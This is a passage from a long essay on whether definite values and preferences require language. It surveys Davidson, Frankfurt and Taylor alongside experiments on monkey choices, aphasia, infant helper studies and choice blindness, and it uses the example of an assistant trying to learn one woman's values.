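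2. He works out probabilities and desirabilities. If two sentences are equally good news, but Ana would mind less if one of them were false, she considers that one less likely. Enough comparisons of this kind give numbers for all her sentences.
3. He connects sentences to the world. If Ana gives a sentence a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, he tentatively translates it as "The coffee is ready". For more theoretical sentences, he looks at how her confidence in one changes with her confidence in others.

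The resulting numbers are not unique. In Ramsey's theory, the probabilities are fixed, and we can choose only the zero and the unit for desirability, as with temperature. Jeffrey's theory leaves more freedom, because it determines desirability only up to a fractional linear transformation, and the probabilities can change along with it. For example, dividing every desirability *D* by 1 + *D*/4, and multiplying the matching probability by that same factor, gives a second account of Ana's preferences.

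| | Probability, first account | Desirability, first account | Probability, second account | Desirability, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter home | 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| Daughter not home | 2/3 | −1 | 1/2 | −4/3 |

As long as no sentence has a desirability of −4 or below, both accounts rank all of Ana's sentences in the same order. So if the only evidence is her preferences among sentences, there is no fact about whether she thinks the chance of her daughter's presence is one in three or one in two. Davidson thought this looseness appropriate. The meanings of a speaker's words are loose in a similar way, because an interpreter can assign them different meanings if he also attributes different beliefs to the speaker. Davidson considered this no more troubling than the fact that we can weigh things in grams or ounces.

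The comparison with grams and ounces works only if the interpreter has Ana's complete ranking of sentences. That ranking includes sentences about the job abroad, so both accounts recommend the same decision. Her 300 evenings do not cover those sentences, and Davidson's procedure does not extrapolate from a short record. It assumes that Ana already has preferences among all the relevant sentences, which someone who doubts that her values are determinate would question. Davidson presented the procedure as a conceptual exercise and denied that it directly showed how people come to understand each other in real life.

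The procedure also does not show that a creature without sentences has no desires. It needs sentences to start, but Jeffrey's original theory is about preferences among propositions, so someone who thinks that a dog prefers some states of affairs to others can apply that theory to the dog.

The interpreter also needs a normative assumption, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*. Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of another person unless we take most of her beliefs to be consistent and, by our own standards, true. In later essays he extended the principle to values, arguing that an interpreter has to read a speaker as sharing many of his evaluations and can find a disagreement about one only against that background. On this view, what a stranger values depends partly on what an interpreter could find reasonable to value.

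### Frey's book collector and the infant

In *Interests and Rights* (1980), the philosopher R. G. Frey argued that animals have needs but no desires. In his example, a book collector wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one. Frey held that believing this means believing that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. He argued that dogs cannot believe that sentences are true, so they have neither such beliefs nor the desires that depend on them. He concluded that animals have no interests of the kind that could give them rights.

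His argument is weaker than Davidson's because it makes every belief a belief about a sentence. An English collector and a German one can believe the same thing about their collections even though they accept different sentences. The argument also leads to an infinite regress, because if believing something always means believing that a sentence is true, then believing that the first sentence is true means believing that a second sentence is true, and so on.

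Tom Regan replied to Frey in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that a dog that goes for a bone wants a certain taste and believes that the bone will provide it. People believe this about bones too, along with things the dog doesn't believe, such as that bones belong to skeletons. Regan thought that creatures could share a concept to a greater or lesser degree. On this view, the dog at the oak could also have a belief about a tree without believing that trees need water.

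Infants are a further difficulty. When a parent holds up a ball and says "ball", the child has to attend to the ball and connect the word with it, and it helps if the child wants the ball. If infants had no beliefs or desires until they could speak, it is hard to see how they would learn to speak. Davidson answered that the early exchanges between parent and child only set up associations between sounds and things, and that the child enters "the domain of thought" in the course of learning to talk. He accepted that there are borderline cases. But a one-year-old who crawls after a ball and a two-year-old who says "want ball" and crawls after it appear to be doing much the same thing for the same reason, and Davidson has to say that the one-year-old does not yet want the ball.

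### Content without sentences

Davidson's critics still had to explain what makes a speechless creature's desire a desire for one thing and not another. The American philosopher David Lewis gave an explanation that does not begin with language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis also used a principle of charity, on which Karl believes and wants roughly what someone with his history ought to.

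In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis added that some properties are more natural than others, and that natural ones are better candidates for the contents of desires. A person's behaviour fits many absurd desires as well as sensible ones. One could say that Karl wants a long life, or that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If Karl was born on a Tuesday, he would act the same way with either desire. Lewis held that the first desire is the right one to attribute because its object is more natural, and that the naturalness of the object is part of what it is to have a desire.

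The proposal doesn't require Karl to talk, so it also applies to the dog. The dog is after the cat, and we can rule out that it thinks of the tree as "the oldest tree in sight" because age plays no part in how it picks out the tree. It would have run to the same oak if there had been an older one next door. The proposal helps less with Ana. It rules out that she values family dinners only until somebody offers her a job abroad, but it doesn't settle whether she cares about the dinners or the dark road, because both are natural things to care about. Lewis can appeal to all the physical facts about her, including how she would react to a taxi home, but her assistant has only the record.

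Daniel Dennett took a less demanding view. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that to have beliefs and desires is to be something whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent. A thermostat barely meets this standard, a dog meets it much better, and a person better still, but there is no point on this scale where real belief begins. On this view, a dog can want something even if some questions about exactly what it wants have no answer.

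Dennett also noted that language makes very precise desires possible but leads people to state desires more precisely than they have them, which complicates Davidson's side of the argument. A restaurant customer can ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and nobody could attribute so specific a desire to a creature that does not talk. But the customer has to order something definite to get lunch, and she might have been just as happy with three eggs. An assistant that took Ana's wording literally would then attribute determinate preferences to her that she did not have.

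Perhaps the dog's desire is definite and English is a poor language for reporting it. Dennett had suggested this in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where he argued that what a dog recognises when it sees a steak may match no English word, since we have no reason to expect its brain to sort things as a dictionary does. Jacob Beck (not the critic of revealed preference theory) developed the idea in *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013). He argued that we most likely can't put animals' thoughts into words because those thoughts have a different format from sentences. Animals seem to represent numbers and durations with something that varies smoothly, like the height of a column of mercury, and that gets less precise for larger amounts. Sentences are bad at stating what such a state represents, just as they are bad at describing a face. So the fact that we cannot say whether the dog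 thinks "oak" or "oldest tree" does not show that its thought has no content.

This is a good reply to the argument from the oak tree, but it does not show that animals' desires are definite in every respect. Content can be real and still vague, like a column of mercury that blurs at the top.

### Desires about desires

If Lewis, Dennett and Jacob Beck are right, dogs and infants want things, but that doesn't settle whether they value anything. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes two drug addicts who both want to take the drug and want not to take it. One of them also wants to act on his desire to abstain, and when he takes the drug he feels that he does so against his will. The other doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called the second addict a *wanton*, and also counted all nonhuman animals and very young children as wantons.

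Having a desire about a desire is not enough. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what the craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug but does not want to take it. The reluctant addict, unlike the doctor, wants a particular desire to determine what he does.

Frankfurt did not say that this takes language, but his account supports the constitutive claim better than Davidson's does. The addict has to represent his own desires and take a position on them. A creature plausibly needs a concept of desire to want its desires to be different, even though it is implausible that a dog needs one to want a bone. Roskies found no compelling evidence that animals have a closely related ability, and she allowed that it might require language, or at least some sophisticated use of symbols. If so, language could be necessary for values of this reflective kind even though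 desires exist without it.

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson questioned whether valuing consists in having desires about one's desires. A desire about a desire is only one more desire, and a person can be as much a wanton about it as about the others. Watson gives the example of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath but sees nothing good in doing so. For Watson, she values what she judges to be good, and her judgement is primarily about the child and what to do, not about her own urges. This brings values closer to language again, since a judgement that something is good looks more like a sentence than a craving does.

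### Taylor on putting a value into words

In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor started from Frankfurt's paper and distinguished two ways people assess their desires. In *weak evaluation*, a person only has to find out which option she feels like more, as when choosing between two pastries, or between a holiday in the north and one in the south. In *strong evaluation*, a person judges the desires themselves as noble or base, brave or cowardly, deep or shallow. A man who refrains from a spiteful remark because it would be petty is evaluating strongly. These contrasts need a vocabulary, because one cannot see an act as petty without some grasp of what would be generous instead.

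Taylor then argued that people begin with a confused or half-formed sense of what matters to them, and that putting it into words changes it. He gave the example of a man who eats too much. The man may see his overeating as a lack of self-respect, so that each cream cake he eats feels like a small defeat, or he may come to see it as a question of how much pleasure to trade for how much health. Taylor thought the new description would change the struggle itself.

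Suppose Ana tells herself that taking the job abroad would mean abandoning her family. A friend suggests that, after years of arranging her life around other people, she would finally be doing something of her own. If Taylor is right, neither description merely reports how much something already mattered to Ana. The one she accepts will partly determine whether the job is a betrayal or a liberation for her. An assistant that asks her about the job can't be neutral either, because she may adopt the words of its question.

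But Taylor held that some articulations are truer than others and that people can deceive themselves with them. This limits how far the claim supports indeterminacy. If Ana would be deceiving herself by calling the move a liberation, something about her must already make that description false. The most natural reading is that her unspoken sense of what matters excludes some answers and leaves others open, like an incomplete preference that could be resolved in several ways. Taylor gave no method for telling an articulation that completes a value from one that replaces it with another. Later experiments on choice blindness, in which people give reasons for choices they never made, suggest that the person herself may not be able to tell.

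### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's Huck Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. On the raft, as Jim gets closer to freedom, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He has grown up believing that a slave is property, and Jim's owner never did Huck any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he answers "white". Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do what he believes is right.

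Jonathan Bennett discussed the scene in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). All the reasons Huck can state favour giving Jim up, and only his feeling for Jim weighs against them. Bennett treated this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, and concluded that people should sometimes check their principles against their sympathies. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gave Huck more credit. On her reading, Huck has come to respond to Jim as a person through spending time with him and talking about their hopes and fears, though he never draws that conclusion in words. He therefore acts for the reason that makes his act right, and deserves praise even though he thinks it wrong.

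Huck speaks fluently, so his case is not a counterexample to Davidson's view, which never required a sentence for each thought. It does count against the strict reading of the constitutive claim, on which a value is definite only if its owner can put that value into words. Huck cannot do this, yet his value is definite enough to make him lie to two men with guns. The case also counts against Watson's view that people value what they judge to be good, unless Huck makes a judgement he cannot state. Taylor could answer that Huck falsely articulates something he feels when he uses words like "stealing" and "conscience", and that better words would change him further.

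It is harder to say what Huck would do about another runaway whom he has heard of but never met. His stated principles predict that he would report the stranger, but they also predicted that he would report Jim. If he protected Jim out of sympathy, he may not feel the same for someone he has never seen. If he acted out of loyalty to a friend, that loyalty would give him no reason to protect the stranger. If Arpaly is right that he was responding to Jim's humanity, he has the same reason to protect the stranger, whether or not he would recognise it. The lie he told from the canoe fits all three explanations, and Huck could not say which is true.

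## 1993 to 2025: experiments on creatures without language and on people explaining their choices

Philosophers have argued about Huck Finn, who could not say why he lied for Jim, and about Davidson's dog, which could not speak. Their arguments depend partly on empirical questions, such as how definite the wants of a creature without language are and whether people who explain a choice are reporting what moved them. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and neuroscientists have run experiments on both questions.

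### Monkeys trading one juice for another

In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility* (2017), Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz had two male rhesus monkeys choose between bundles of two liquids on most days for several months. A bundle might contain 0.4 ml of blackcurrant juice and 0.1 ml of grape juice. Bars on a touch screen showed the amounts in each of two bundles, and the monkey touched one and then drank it.

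To measure how a monkey traded one juice for the other, the experimenters kept one bundle fixed. They added a little grape juice to the second bundle and varied its blackcurrant juice until the monkey picked each bundle half the time, which they took as indifference. Each indifference point took 80 trials to find, and they found 921. They then drew curves through the points a monkey treated as equally good, and the curves for better and worse bundles did not cross. One monkey gave up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice. Those choices roughly fit a utility function that adds the amount of blackcurrant juice to twice the amount of grape juice. It gives 0.6 both to the bundle above and to one with 0.2 ml of each juice.

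Such curves also predicted new choices. When the researchers left out some points and predicted them from the rest, they missed by 0.02 ml on average, and by 0.04 ml when they left out a whole curve. The monkeys were also consistent, though they chose the better bundle only most of the time. Transitivity requires that a monkey that prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. In the most demanding tests, the monkeys violated this rule in 0.4 to 8.5% of trials. Adding a third bundle did not change which of the first two they preferred.

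This is good evidence that a creature without language can have a definite ranking, and that an observer can extrapolate from it to mixtures the animal has never been offered. But the experiment used only two animals, and they had practiced for months with a fixed range of rewards. In an early test on an inexperienced monkey, the curve depended on which end the experimenters started from. The discrepancy did not reappear in the experienced monkeys, so practice may have produced some of the order the experiment measured.

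People and monkeys behave similarly in comparable experiments. In the milkshake study of 2020, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues tested people using the same design and analysis as for the monkeys. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) tested both species on a stricter rule, the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing the same third prize into two gambles should not change which gamble is better. Humans and monkeys made comparable choices and broke the rule in comparable ways. In *Risky choice*, an experiment with three monkeys and thousands of gambles, the animals rarely reversed their preferences, but the strength of those preferences often shifted.

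Animals are also susceptible to decoys. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, and adding it often makes people favour the option it resembles. Parrish et al. (2018) list similar effects in starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees, grey jays, cats and monkeys. The older consistency tests on rats and pigeons used average choices, and Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021) caution that an animal's average can look rational even if the animal does not maximise one utility function each time. These experiments suggest that language is not the main source of either consistency or inconsistency in preferences over food and drink.

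### Neurons that track what an option is worth

A monkey could choose "as if" it had a utility function without anything in its brain corresponding to one. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts, and reported neurons that seemed to encode the juices' value to the monkey. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of cell. Some responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, some to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and some only to which juice that was. If a monkey treats one drop of apple juice as equal to three drops of water, a cell of the second kind responds about equally when the monkey takes either, although the volume and taste are different.

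The cells' activity did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right. Davidson's man might have taken the apple because it was on his left, but in the monkeys' case the recordings give a physical reason to discard that description. The response to apple juice also stayed the same whether the alternative was grape juice or water. If choice depends on a fixed number for each juice, the choices must be transitive, which may help to explain why monkeys are so consistent. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* extends the result to bundles. In two monkeys, the signals followed the indifference curves that the animals' choices had traced.

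A signal can accompany a choice without influencing it, so other researchers interfered with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) describes experiments in which a weak electric current raised the value of one juice and made monkeys choose it more often. A stronger current made their choices more erratic. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which people with damage to this area violated transitivity more often than matched controls when choosing between foods.

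Other neuroscientists doubt that the brain represents value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value as experimenters estimate it. They propose that animals may learn directly what to do in each kind of situation, without first calculating what each option is worth. That would resemble the habit explanation of Ana's evenings. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that the area represents the structure of a task and uses it to predict outcomes, of which value is only one. They point out that animals don't need the area for simple choices whose values they have experienced directly. Similarly, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage there leaves basic food preferences intact.

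The stimulation results make it hard to dismiss the signal as a by-product, but they do not show that a monkey's preferences are found only there, or that the signal is a value rather than a prediction that feeds into one. They give the internalist view limited support, because two monkeys that take the same cup for different reasons may well differ in measurable activity, as Quine's physical test requires.

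Ana's decision about the job abroad is very different from the choices in these experiments. Brain imaging has found value-related activity in the same region when people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a rescue in hypothetical choices, but all those people could talk. Padoa-Schioppa has conjectured, in an article from WashU Medicine, that one circuit serves choices of juice, careers and spouses. If so, Ana's brain might contain a number for the value of the job. That number would help an assistant predict whether she will accept, but it would not by itself separate the influence of her family from that of the dark road, because it combines everything that matters to her.

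### Adults who lost language

Some adults lose most of their language after a stroke, a condition called aphasia. If Davidson was right about language and desire, severe aphasia should severely impair a person's ability to want things as well as their ability to converse.

Thought mostly does not depend on language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes, while some people with serious intellectual impairments speak fluently. In imaging of healthy adults, the brain areas that respond to sentences respond little when people do sums or solve logic puzzles. In a 2005 study by Rosemary Varley and co-workers, three men with severe aphasia could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a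 sentence, yet they could subtract in either order and use brackets in calculations.

Observations of everyday communication give more direct evidence about wanting. According to *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition*, people with aphasia generally know what they want to say, and when speech fails they try drawing, writing or gesture. Someone who rejects three drawings and accepts the fourth seems to have wanted something definite before finding a way to express it.

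The evidence on reasoning is more mixed than Fedorenko and colleagues' title might suggest. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* found that people with the most severe language deficits did particularly badly on some nonverbal problems, such as sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review of brain injuries, likewise reports that aphasia clearly impairs some nonverbal tasks and affects others less. It is difficult to tell whether language loss causes these impairments, because a stroke large enough to destroy language often damages neighbouring areas too.

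Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts, which people use chiefly to communicate with themselves. Much of the evidence from aphasia is compatible with this view. A woman who loses her speech at sixty has had decades to form her ideas of loyalty or fairness with the help of words, and she may keep those ideas after losing the words. Aphasia is therefore evidence against the claim that a definite value depends on a *present* ability to state it, but it provides little evidence about whether she could have acquired the value without language.

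### Deaf adults who grew up without a language

Deaf people who grow up without access to speech or signing provide a closer test case for the dispute. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* also describes a woman known as Chelsea, who was born deaf and was 32 when she first received hearing aids and encountered spoken and signed language. She learned only a limited amount of either. She did well on several tasks involving shapes and space, but much worse on the card-sorting task and on completing abstract visual patterns.

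Chelsea is one person, and she had missed schooling and ordinary conversation as well as grammar, so her scores do not isolate the effect of language. The tests also measured how well she reasoned, not what she cared about or whether she cared about it consistently.

Research in Nicaragua is closer to the subject of values, though its participants did have a language. In the late 1970s and 1980s, deaf children who met at new schools there created a sign language, which at first had few signs for thinking and knowing. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that signers from the first group, by then adults, often failed to predict what a person with a false belief would do. Younger signers, who had learned a richer version of the language, did better. When tested again two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for mental states and predicted better than before.

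This supports Davidson's link between language and the concept of belief, at least in the demanding sense that Roskies distinguished. It does not support his conclusion about desire, because nothing in the results suggests that the older signers lacked desires before they learned a sign for "know". It also makes it more plausible that Frankfurt's reflective kind of valuing, which involves taking a position on one's own states of mind, develops late or poorly without the relevant vocabulary, although nobody in the study was asked to take such a position.

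### Infants and the helpful puppet

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published apparent evidence that infants make moral evaluations before they can speak. Infants watched a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between these two, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants showed no such preference when the pushed object had no eyes and did not move by itself.

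Critics suggested a simpler explanation. The climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push, and infants may like whatever they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations by varying where the climber looked. She found that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards the top of the hill, which made its goal clear, and she concluded that bouncing could not account for the preference.

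But other laboratories had trouble reproducing it. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to reproduce a related experiment about opening a box, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. Both attempts failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of the 32 infants reached for the helper.

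ManyBabies, an international group of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together, conducted the largest test, and Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published the results in 2025. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the version with a climber, 49.3% chose the helper. In a version with an inanimate object, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. With that many infants, the study would very probably have detected even a 60 to 40 preference.

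The question is not quite settled. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* counts the ManyBabies study among the failed replications but reports a positive result of its own. Its experiment used slightly older infants and a different scene involving a ball, and measured where the infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach, but it is weaker evidence of valuing, since people look longer at many things they don't prefer.

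After ManyBabies, the 2007 experiment is not strong evidence that infants have moral values. But the failed replication doesn't show that the constitutive claim is true, because infants might care about things this puppet show doesn't reveal. It also doesn't cast doubt on the desire of the one-year-old who crawls after a ball.

### Explaining a choice that somebody else made

If definite values need words, people's accounts of their own choices should at least reflect what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and co-workers tested this in 2005 with a card trick. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph, except on three trials, when the experimenter secretly handed over the other one. On some trials, the experimenter also asked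 the participant to explain the choice.

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps when they happened, and that 70% remained undetected when the experimenters asked about them afterwards. Participants who missed a swap explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and his co-workers called this *choice blindness*. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that they also compared the explanations for real and swapped choices on how certain, specific and emotional they were, and found no significant difference.

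A listener therefore could not tell from the manner of an explanation whether it was about a real choice, which is a problem for an assistant that relies on what people say. But the faces were of strangers, and many participants may have found both about equally attractive. If so, accepting the wrong one would have mattered little to them. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* concludes that poor memory alone cannot explain choice blindness.

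The trick also works with politics, where people might be expected to have firmer views. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed Swedish voters before a close election and secretly moved some of their answers to the opposite side. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the resulting overall political score. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked 136 people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on personality traits, then changed most of their answers to moderate ones. When asked to explain themselves, 94% accepted the moderate position as their own.

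*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found that it is almost impossible to trick people about statements they very strongly agree with. Choice blindness therefore seems to be concentrated where people care moderately or haven't thought much.

### Misreporting a value, or making one

These results can be read in two ways. The participant may already have had a preference and misreported it, which would be a case of underdetermination. Or she may have had no settled preference, or only a weak one, and formed a new one by explaining her choice. In that case her value was indeterminate until she spoke, and her words were accurate afterwards.

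The two readings also suggest different predictions. If people misreport a value when they explain a choice, the value should still guide them, and this should be apparent again once they no longer have the explanation in mind. If explaining the choice creates the value instead, it should last, and it should be stronger in someone who has argued for it than in someone who has only accepted it.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* found signs in people's pupils and behaviour that they register some swaps without reporting them. This favours the first reading, because something in them still distinguishes the face they chose from the one they were handed. But it shows only that a trace of the original choice survives, which may not amount to a preference.

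The best support for the second reading is a 2018 experiment on political attitudes by Thomas Strandberg and co-workers. They asked 140 people for their opinions and secretly reversed some of the answers. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while another also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week later, both groups had moved towards the altered answers. The group that had given arguments moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

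This comes close to a laboratory demonstration of Taylor's claim that putting something into words changes it. Both groups received the same false information, so the extra shift in the second group must come from arguing for the position. But the experimenters measured the new attitude with the same kind of rating scale they had tampered with. A participant might remember her argument a week later and want her rating to match it, yet still vote as she would have anyway. The study shows a lasting change in what people say they value, but it doesn't establish how much their conduct changes.

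### The students who explained their taste in posters

An older experiment, reported in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), did look at conduct. In it, 43 female students at the University of Virginia saw five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, mostly cats with captions. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about unrelated matters, such as why they had chosen their university course. All the students rated the posters. Then, while the experimenter was out of the room, each chose one to take home as a gift.

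| | Wrote about something else | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a painting | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later, in standardised units | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The satisfaction score combined what the students had done with the poster and what they said about it. The researchers telephoned each student and asked whether she still had the poster, whether she had hung it up, whether she planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and how much money she would want for it.

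Wilson and colleagues explain the result by which reasons are easy to put into words. The students found more good things than bad things to write about the humorous posters, but a similar number of each about the paintings. Their ratings then followed the reasons they had written, with an average correlation of 0.93. On this account, a student who writes that the cat is funny and the colours of the Monet are dull comes to prefer the cat. Weeks later, she no longer thinks about her reasons when she looks at her wall, so she goes back to judging pictures in her usual way and regrets the choice. This is the first reading, in which a person still has a value even when she describes it wrongly.

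The data don't settle whether this account is right. Nobody asked the students what they liked before they wrote their reasons, so their "initial" preference is inferred from the other group. The account also implies that students who gave reasons and still chose a painting should have been content. Yet they scored −0.10, against 0.23 for students who chose a painting without giving reasons, and this difference makes up a large part of the overall gap. Some of them may have switched from one painting to the other, or giving reasons may have lowered their satisfaction in some other way, for instance by making them notice faults. The groups are too small to rule out either possibility, and Wilson and colleagues call for a more direct test.

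The effect was larger among students who had taken few art courses. Their satisfaction was 0.21 if they gave no reasons and −0.54 if they did, compared with 0.14 and −0.02 for the other students. This is consistent with Wilson and Schooler's earlier *Thinking too much* (1991), in which 49 students rated strawberry jams and those who first analysed their reasons agreed less with experts. There was a similar effect when 243 students chose courses. But agreement with experts is a poor measure of whether a student likes a jam, which is why the poster study measured satisfaction.

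Wilson and colleagues also note that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt attitudes in the same way. This matters to anyone who learns values by asking. An assistant trying to learn why Ana goes home might get a better answer by asking "How did you feel on the evenings you stayed late?" than by asking directly, "Why do you go home?"

The poster study followed people for about 25 days and Strandberg's study of political attitudes for a week, and the two measured different things. Strandberg's participants might have drifted back by the fourth week. The results therefore do not establish that tastes in posters exist before words while political attitudes do not.

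### The hypothesis that people construct preferences when asked

Psychologists have a general name for the second reading. The *construction of preference* is the hypothesis that people often have no ready-made ranking to look up, and put one together when a question or a choice requires it, using whatever the situation makes prominent. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic supplied the classic evidence in 1971 with pairs of gambles such as these:

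| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of −$1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of −$2 | $3.94 |

Many people choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Of 173 participants in one experiment, 127 did this every time they had chosen the likelier prize. A common explanation is that naming a price makes people think of the prize in dollars, whereas choosing draws their attention to the odds.

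If a person has a single ranking of the two gambles, at least one of the two answers must misstate it. Someone who thinks the preference already existed can say that the choice reflects it and the price is a mistake, or the reverse, but the data do not show which, so either claim needs a normative assumption. Someone who thinks preferences are constructed says that there was no ranking until the experimenter asked, and that the answer depends on how he asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited *The Construction of Preference*, which reprints the poster study by Wilson and colleagues. The study fits the book's theme a little awkwardly, because its explanation relies on an older preference that comes back.

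Preferences can be constructed without speech. One of the two conflicting responses is the choice of a gamble, which doesn't require speech, and decoys alter the preferences of honeybees. Choosing may also change what an animal likes. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reviews findings that people come to like an option more after they choose it and less after they reject it. In 2007 Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom reported a similar effect in four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Monkeys that had seemed to like three colours of sweet equally chose between two of them, and then tended to prefer the third colour to the one they had rejected.

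The economist M. Keith Chen pointed out a flaw in this kind of experiment. Suppose a monkey has slight but fixed preferences among colours A, B and C, and every order is equally likely. If it chooses A over B, only three orders remain: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. C ranks above B in two of them, so the monkey should prefer C to B two thirds of the time even if choosing has not changed its preferences. Egan, Bloom and Santos responded in 2010 with a version where the animals and children chose without seeing the options, so the choice could not reveal an earlier preference. The animals and children still devalued the option they had not chosen.

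If that result is right, the construction of preferences is as much a problem for the behavioural view as for views that rely on speech. Offering a choice to discover a preference may help create it, just as asking a question may. Repeated measurement may have had this effect on the monkeys offered juice bundles, whose choices became consistent over months of testing.

These results fit better with people having definite preferences on some questions and loose ones on others than with the extreme position that people have no preferences until somebody asks. Few of the Virginia students in the comparison group wanted a cat poster, and people with very strong political views rejected the altered answers. Words and choices both seem to shape loose preferences more than definite ones. Ana's preference about a job abroad that she has never considered is probably loose, even if her love of her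 family is definite.

### Fairness to a stranger

Most of these experiments concern juice, sweets or puppets. An AI that extrapolates a person's values would more often need to know about values such as honesty, loyalty or fairness to people she will never meet. Experimenters cannot hand a subject fairness to strangers as they can juice, and the constitutive claim is most plausible for values of this kind. The philosopher Guy Dove, interviewed by The New York Times (2024) about Fedorenko and colleagues' paper, accepted that thought does not need language but argued that language can enhance it. For example, he said, people may think about democracy by rehearsing conversations.

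In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber when a neighbour got a grape for the same work. But a monkey that objects to getting less than its neighbour may not care whether other monkeys are treated equally, and later researchers argued that the monkeys may only have been frustrated at seeing a better food. In a 2011 study by Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville, 15-month-olds looked longer when someone divided food unequally between two strangers. This suggests that the infants expected an equal division, but it doesn't show that they would give anything up to bring one about.

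A test of whether a participant without language values fairness would require the participant to give something up so that one stranger gets as much as another. The participant would have to keep doing this when the goods, the people and the reasons for the inequality change, because a participant following a rule such as "make the piles look the same" would pass the simplest version. The juice experiments used 80 trials to find one point of indifference, and a comparable study of fairness would need to find many.

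People with severe aphasia could take part in such an experiment, using pictures and real money. If their choices formed a consistent pattern across new cases, this would show that a definite moral value can survive the loss of the words for it. To show that such a value can also form without words, researchers would need adults like Chelsea before she was 32, but anyone who finds such a person has an obligation to offer her a language first.

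## 2000 to 2026: computing a reward function from behaviour, and proofs of what behaviour leaves open

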